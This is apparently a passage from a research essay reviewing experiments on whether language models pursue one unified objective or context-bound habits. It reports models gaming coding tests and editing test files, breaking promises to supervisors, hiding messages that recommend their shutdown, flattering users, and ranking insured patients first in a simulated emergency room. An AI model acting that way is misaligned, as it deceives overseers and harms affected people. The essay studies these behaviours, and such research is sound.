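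They also built a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told agents to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. At each step, critical patients had a 20% chance of dying, and messages urged the agent to rank patients by the severity of their condition. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first, and most returned to that ranking when they took over a run that had drifted from it. Mazeika and colleagues found that language models often rank saving lives highly when asked to compare outcomes. A strong general preference for saving lives should have drawn the models away from the assigned goal here. Either the instructions outweighed that preference, or the models didn't treat the simulated deaths as real. Each model ran only five times in this setting, so small differences between models mean little.

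### Errors that change from run to run

Most of the tests above look at the direction of departures. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error has any consistent direction. They run a model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

*Bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* measures how much its answers differ between runs. Incoherence is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose answers vary but average out to the correct one.

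The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions, variance made up a larger share of the errors. Longer reasoning might only be a sign of a harder question, so they also split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning was substantially more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

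Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and, less clearly, less coherent on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, but an agent often can't average its actions because it can't undo them. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of capable AIs on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

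A high incoherence score doesn't mean that a model's errors point in no direction. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability p and the right answer otherwise. In the squared-error version of the formula, bias² is 2p² and variance is 2p(1 − p), so

incoherence = 2p(1 − p) / 2p = 1 − p

A model that makes the same error 10% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9, so a model that sabotaged one task in ten in exactly the same way would look almost entirely incoherent. This weakens the inference from variance to the absence of a goal. It doesn't undermine the finding about longer reasoning within each question, because accuracy was similar in both halves.

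One experiment by Hägele and colleagues shows that high variance is compatible with a unified objective. They trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function, so the training data had a single objective. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the largest networks' errors were mostly variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

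The measure also compares runs of the same task, whereas the two hypotheses disagree about different contexts. A model that always went for the cheese in wide corridors and always for the corner in narrow ones would have no variance in either, yet it would be a textbook case of context-bound heuristics. To bring the measure to bear on unity, we could split each departure from the assigned goal into three parts:

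departure = shared tendency + tendency in this context + noise in this run

An agent's departures from its given goal can include a part that stays constant across contexts, a part that varies with context, and noise between runs. Hägele and colleagues separate the noise from the other two. The constant and context-dependent parts are evidence about the model's objectives, as is whether a fixed trade-off can predict the context-dependent part from what is at stake in each context. Noise counts against reliable execution, unless the model changes its goal between runs, which would count against a unified objective. Recording which wrong outcome an agent heads for, as well as how often it fails, would reveal such changes.

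Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers, where they believe the training signal matched what developers wanted. They say bias could dominate where the training signal is wrong. Goal misgeneralization might also add bias, even where the signal is right. These benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about the kind of failure that would most suggest a single learned objective.

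### Twelve features of a situation

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied departures in a wider range of settings in *Propensity Inference*. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down or marking a security alert as spam. They randomly varied 12 features of each environment and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

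Six of the features should matter to an agent that pursues outcomes strategically: a goal in the system prompt, a conflict between the model's goal and people's, a threat to the model, human review of its actions, whether the bad action would work, and whether its reasoning is private. The other six included instructions to avoid misbehaving, instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant text, and the date. The researchers used logistic regression, as Mini and colleagues did for the maze network, with a baseline for each model and environment and a separate effect for each feature. Each effect multiplies the odds of a bad action, so one that raises the rate from 1% to 2% also raises it from 33% to 50%.

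To compare the two groups of features, they measured how much each group improved the fit alone and how much both improved it together. If the strategic features improved it by 60 units, the others by 50, and both by 100, the strategic share would be (60 − 50 + 100) / 200, or 55%. The actual share was slightly over half, with most models between 30% and 70%, and it didn't clearly rise or fall with capability.

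A goal conflict takes up several paragraphs of some prompts, so it could also work as a cue that makes a certain kind of story seem likely. A strategic share of about half therefore doesn't mean that models are half strategic. Whether the bad action would work is a better test, because an agent pursuing an outcome has little reason to misbehave when that can't bring the outcome about. Changing whether the action would work had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that the models respond more to salient parts of the story than to consequences. They caution that they conveyed whether the action would work more subtly than the conflicts and threats, and that they don't know what the models believed.

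The result is consistent with what Zhou and Ackerman found in their writing tasks, where the outcomes at stake barely changed how well models wrote. Both results are evidence against the idea that these models pursue a stable set of outcomes wherever they can. The models could still have a unified objective of a different kind, such as doing what a character in their position would be expected to do.

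Goals in the system prompt and goal conflicts had much more consistent effects. When either had a large effect, it increased bad behaviour in 92% of cases, so the models' responses to them seem to generalise across environments. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts, though models varied a lot. The recent Claude models reacted most strongly, but in one environment they did so by asking the user for clarification instead of sending an email, which may be harmless. These models also often remarked that they were being tested.

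The environments aren't typical of ordinary use, because the researchers had to adjust them before any bad behaviour appeared. They did this using random combinations of features and models, which reduces the risk of building the expected answer into the tests.

Their data could support a more direct test of unity. The researchers added up one fixed effect per feature, which is a kind of fixed trade-off. They fitted this model both across many environments at once and to each language model and environment separately. A tester could estimate a language model's 12 effects from ten environments and use them to predict how its behaviour changes in the eleventh. If its responses are general, these effects should predict the changes almost as well as effects estimated in the eleventh environment itself. If its responses depend on context, the predictions should fail, and the tester could check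 whether they fail in the kinds of environment named beforehand.

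## Does retraining a model in one context change its behaviour in others?

The tests so far vary the situation and leave the trained model unchanged. A tester can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further, usually on a narrow set of examples. In a retraining test, the tester corrects a behaviour in one context and then checks whether it also changes in contexts the retraining didn't include.

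Suppose a mouse runs to the corner in every maze, and its developers retrain it to fetch the cheese, but only in mazes with wide corridors. If the mouse had one goal in all mazes and retraining replaced it, the mouse should now fetch the cheese in narrow corridors too. If it had a separate drive for each kind of maze, it should still run to the corner in the narrow ones. The earlier experiments didn't test this. The CoinRun experiment that put the coin in a random place in 2% of levels trained a new agent instead of retraining the old one, and the two-stage maze agents were trained both times in the same mazes.

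### Choosing what to leave out

Suppose a customer-service model promises refunds to people who don't qualify, and its developers fine-tune it on such chats until it stops. The training might have strengthened a general aim to be honest, or it might have taught the model to turn down refund requests.

| Situation | If the model now aims to be honest | If it learned to turn down refunds |
|---|---|---|
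| Customer doesn't qualify, as in the training | Turns the customer down | Turns the customer down |
| Customer does qualify | Grants the refund | May turn the customer down |
| Summary of a weak research result | Stops overstating it | Still overstates it |

Improved research summaries would not by themselves show that the model had become more honest, because a model that had only become more cautious would also tone them down. The case of the customer who does qualify distinguishes the two, because an honest model would tell that customer so and a merely cautious one might not.

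A correction can also stay local in a model with a unified objective. If a model's one aim is to do whatever earns a high score, the correction may teach it only that refund chats are scored for honesty, which gives it no reason to change its research summaries. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training could change such a model's beliefs about what is rewarded in particular settings without changing its preferences. A local change is therefore evidence for context-bound heuristics only if the tester has some reason to rule out this explanation.

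### Habits that spread without a goal

The opposite error is to take any spread as a sign of a goal. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned language models to use the word "goblin" in answers to all kinds of questions. They trained each model under one of 15 system prompts and then tested it under the others. They did the same for three more behaviours: shorter reasoning, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and writing code that passes only the visible tests. With two base models, this made 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how local each behaviour was with

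narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and in 30% on average elsewhere, the narrowness is 60 points.

The goblin habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but it did not spread with some other training prompts. Zhao and colleagues think that language models have a default persona, the helpful assistant they become without special instructions, and that this persona influences their behaviour under every other prompt. In their view, training under a prompt close to the default changes this persona, so the habit spreads to other prompts.

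To test this, they averaged each model's activations over 10,000 web texts under every prompt and measured how far each average lay from the default one. They did this before the fine-tuning. Greater distance went with narrower spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Distance therefore accounts for roughly half of the variation in the first model and a third in the second. They also moved a "playful" prompt closer to the default by training the model to answer under it as it normally would. Behaviours taught under that prompt afterwards spread further:

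| Behaviour | Narrowness without the move | Narrowness after it |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Agreeing with wrong solutions | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Gaming coding tests | 18.5 | −0.1 |

A shared persona can carry a habit, such as mentioning goblins, across contexts without a shared goal. The same model can also appear to have one objective or many habits, depending on which prompt the tester used when correcting it. The training method also affects the result. When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from a reference persona during reinforcement learning, gaming of coding tests fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried.

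One remedy is to teach an arbitrary habit in the same context, as a control. If correcting a model's lies under some prompt reduces lying elsewhere by 30 points, but a goblin habit trained under that prompt also increases by 25 points elsewhere, the persona could explain most of the result. A single control wouldn't be enough, because behaviours differ a lot in how easily they spread, as the table shows.

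A shared persona could also explain *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar explanation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open-source models showed the effect consistently.

### How far one trait pulls others along

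In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward in one domain and measured its behaviour in others. Training it to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

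Correcting one fault can also reduce another. Training against sycophancy cut the length of the model's answers from 347 to 178 tokens, and training against padding cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. Both faults could come from a single aim of pleasing whatever scores the answers. They could also be linked because flattery takes up space, although praise is unlikely to account for half of an answer. In the same paper, a detector of exploitation trained on either sycophancy or padding worked fairly well on the other (0.75–0.77, where 0.5 is guessing), but transfer between either fault and the gaming of coding tests was weak (0.55–0.62). So the behaviour spread between coding and sycophancy even though the model seems to represent the two quite differently.

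If several traits serve one goal, training a model to strengthen any of them should strengthen the others, and the effect should run both ways. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) roughly tests this by training models toward one trait and measuring the change in others, which it calls *spillover*. Spillover in one direction predicted spillover in the other moderately well when models learned by reinforcement (a correlation of 0.56), but poorly when they learned by imitating examples (0.18). The best predictor of a model's spillover was the spillover in other models trained with the same data and method, with correlations of 0.63 for reinforcement learning and 0.71 for imitation. This suggests that much of the spillover comes from associations that all these models learned from similar text, and little from anything specific to one model, such as its own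 goal. The evidence is indirect, though, because models with similar training might also have similar goals.

Other changes mostly affect behaviour close to the training context. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward a risk aversion of β = 0.0045, and its choices between portfolios it hadn't trained on gave an estimate of 0.00456. The match is close, but the test used the same format as the training. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), models trained mostly on financial lotteries then answered a questionnaire about five kinds of risk. Their attitudes to financial risk changed the most, and their attitudes to health, ethical, social and recreational risk changed much less. This is only weak evidence for context-bound heuristics, because a model with one objective could easily take more financial risks without becoming more willing to take recreational ones. A better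 test would be to have the model advise a user on a mortgage, where money is still at stake but the choice isn't between lotteries.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on examples of good behaviour made them behave worse, mainly on tests in the same domain as the training data. Failures did not increase considerably on tests of other domains or of general alignment. For Llama-3.2-3B, training on privacy examples raised the rate of privacy failures to 31.2%, while training on safety examples raised it to 13%. If fine-tuning had given the models a worse overall objective, they should have got worse in every domain.

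### Teaching a model a small new task

A tester can also fine-tune a model on a task it has never seen, using too few examples to determine the answer, and see how it extrapolates from them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this an *inductive bias probe* in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some ways of extrapolating over others. The paper studies *world models*, the internal representations of how a domain works that a network might build while learning to predict sequences.

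One of their domains is a line of squares. A network reads commands such as "right, right, left" and learns to predict which commands can come next. Starting from square 1, that sequence ends on square 2, and so does "right, stay, stay". Vafa and colleagues give each square a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a small set of labelled sequences, and repeat this with many labellings. A network that keeps track of the square should pass two checks:

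1. It gives the same label to sequences that end on the same square.
2. Across many labellings, it often gives different labels to sequences that end on different squares.

The second check is necessary because a network that labels everything 0 passes the first one perfectly. Vafa and colleagues score both checks so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. With five squares, every network always predicted legal commands. An older recurrent network scored 0.782 and 0.921 on the two checks, but a transformer scored only 0.483 and 0.677. Current language models are transformers.

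The best-known result concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. True gravity follows

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

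where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law each time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had built a separate law for each sample.

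The fine-tuning might have caused this failure, even though it looks like a clear case of local rules. The network may hold something close to the right law in a form that the new task didn't use, or training on forces may have damaged what it had learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises the second possibility in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics". *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the failure as unclear.

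Networks trained on moves from the board game Othello extrapolated poorly from the state of the board. But Vafa and colleagues found that the networks made more similar predictions for boards with the same legal next moves. The networks were simplifying the board consistently, by ignoring details that never mattered in training. Similarly, an agent that fails the test for one goal may still be pursuing a different goal that nobody proposed, rather than just following a collection of habits.

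To use this method on goals, a tester would fine-tune a model on a few choices that several values could explain, and see which value it extends to new choices. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models were first trained on different documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and the other explained them by pro-American values. Both models were then fine-tuned on the same chats expressing those preferences, and each extended them according to the value in its own documents. The chats alone therefore didn't determine how the change would spread. This suggests that testers could use the method to infer the values of a model whose training history is unknown.

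### An objective installed on purpose

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration that training can produce one hidden objective. They first gave a language model documents describing biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases. When tested, it also exploited others that the training had never rewarded.

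Suppose the documents describe two made-up biases in reward models, one for answers that contain a proverb and one for code with long variable names. The two features have nothing else in common. If training rewards a model only for proverbs and it also starts using longer variable names, a proverb habit can't explain the longer names. An aim of doing whatever reward models like explains both changes. Because the two behaviours would serve the same goal but differ in style and subject, a shared persona is a less natural explanation here than it is for goblins. It is still possible, because the model might have adopted the role of "an AI that games its reward model", which the documents made easy to imagine.

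The documents also limit what we can conclude from this result, because they grouped the biases under one heading before training rewarded any of them. The model only had to learn to act on a category it already had. The result shows that developers can install a unified objective and that testing held-out biases can reveal it. It gives little reason to think that ordinary training, without such documents, would combine a model's separate heuristics into one objective.

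Even a tendency deliberately trained into a model may not carry over to other contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about misaligned AI became less aligned in settings close to those documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. The effect also didn't extend to more realistic chat and agent tests, where the model scored about the same as models trained on documents about aligned AI.

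### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues retrain a model's beliefs instead of its behaviour. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its outputs, will reward. If that dependence holds in many tasks, one short description covers the model's behaviour in all of them.

They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two. None of the documents describes what AI models do, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues then count how often each copy uses the style and compute

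gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents include an opposing authority because, when they described only one, models drew their own conclusions about the others. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain way of writing lists, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote its lists that way. It was still trying to please the leadership, based on a new belief about what they wanted, but a tester would have mistaken this for obedience to EU law.

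Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models they had trained to serve a known authority. On short Python tasks, it identified the correct authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to serve users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to the model's weak training and to the original model's own leaning.

Researchers examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the task only by using it.

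| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader said to reward finishing | Promises broken, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. It also widened in a second test, where the model could falsify a report. In the early version, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its original level, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. Fine-tuning thus changed the behaviour it was meant to measure, but comparing two copies trained on mirrored documents removes at least the part of the change that both share.

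The most useful evidence on whether a model has one objective comes from two models that learned to edit test files when Redwood Research rewarded them for passing coding tests. An aim of satisfying the grader would affect whether a model builds a list with a loop or a compact one-line expression, while a habit of editing test files would not. Højmark and colleagues therefore expected the cheating models to follow the grader's taste more closely. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the shift toward the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15 points, but the documents described OpenAI's grader, which may mean little to a model from another company. This is one of the few retraining results that the narrow-habit hypothesis clearly failed to predict.

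It covers coding, however, and Højmark and colleagues don't claim that reward-seeking is general. They suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb for satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning. By the definition used here, that model's goal would be a context-bound drive because it needs a trigger, however broad the goal is once triggered. They also found that models sometimes failed to recall the implanted beliefs in complex tasks, so a small gap in a new setting could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward there or that it didn't recall the belief.

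### Behaviour that survives a correction elsewhere

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether training on good behaviour in one context removes bad behaviour in another. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, either mixed with ordinary helpful chat or followed by it. Then they asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for. In one condition, a system prompt also told it to format its answer like code.

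| Training | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | near 0% | 0.41% |

In the first two rows, the model's behaviour depends on a superficial cue. But the training data paired bad behaviour with code and good behaviour with chat, so a model that tells the two apart has learned what it was shown. The third row is the real test of correction, and its result goes against the paper's title. The 0.41% rate is about 10 answers in 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions. Models trained mostly on insecure code gave harmful answers about a quarter of the time under the same prompt, so the chat training probably removed nearly all of the problem in a format it never covered. The remaining harmful answers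 matter for safety, but the spread of the correction to a new format is the more important finding on whether the model has one objective or many heuristics.

Some trained behaviours are triggered by the wording of a prompt rather than its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the original one. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also led them to make the claim at a substantial rate, though this varied a great deal between training runs. A model that followed the meaning of its instructions would treat the two prompts differently, so this is good evidence for a context-bound trigger, at least for behaviour learned from a few dozen examples.

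MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a comparable split in a more realistic setting. Models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's production training environments became misaligned more broadly, and their misaligned behaviour persisted in agentic tasks after chat-style safety training. Character training may have similar limits. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), character-trained versions of gpt-oss-20b still learned to cheat when reinforcement learning on coding tasks rewarded it, although a reward for cheating is a harder test than a change of setting.

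Context-bound heuristics easily explain MacDiarmid's result, with one set of habits for chat and another for agentic work. A single learned objective of scoring highly everywhere also explains it, if the safety training taught the model only that chats are scored for good behaviour. A 2025 anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI gives some support to the second explanation. In that study, Schoen and colleagues trained models not to scheme in some settings and tested them in others. According to Højmark and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that study, the training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. There is no obvious reason why awareness of graders would make a simple habit generalize less.

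A tester could compare the two explanations by fine-tuning two copies of the model after the chat training. One copy would train on documents stating that graders also penalize misbehaviour in agentic tasks while the model's developers are indifferent to it, and the other on documents with the roles reversed. If the model wants high scores, the first copy should behave much better than the second. If the misbehaviour is a habit that agentic tasks trigger, the two copies should behave about equally badly.
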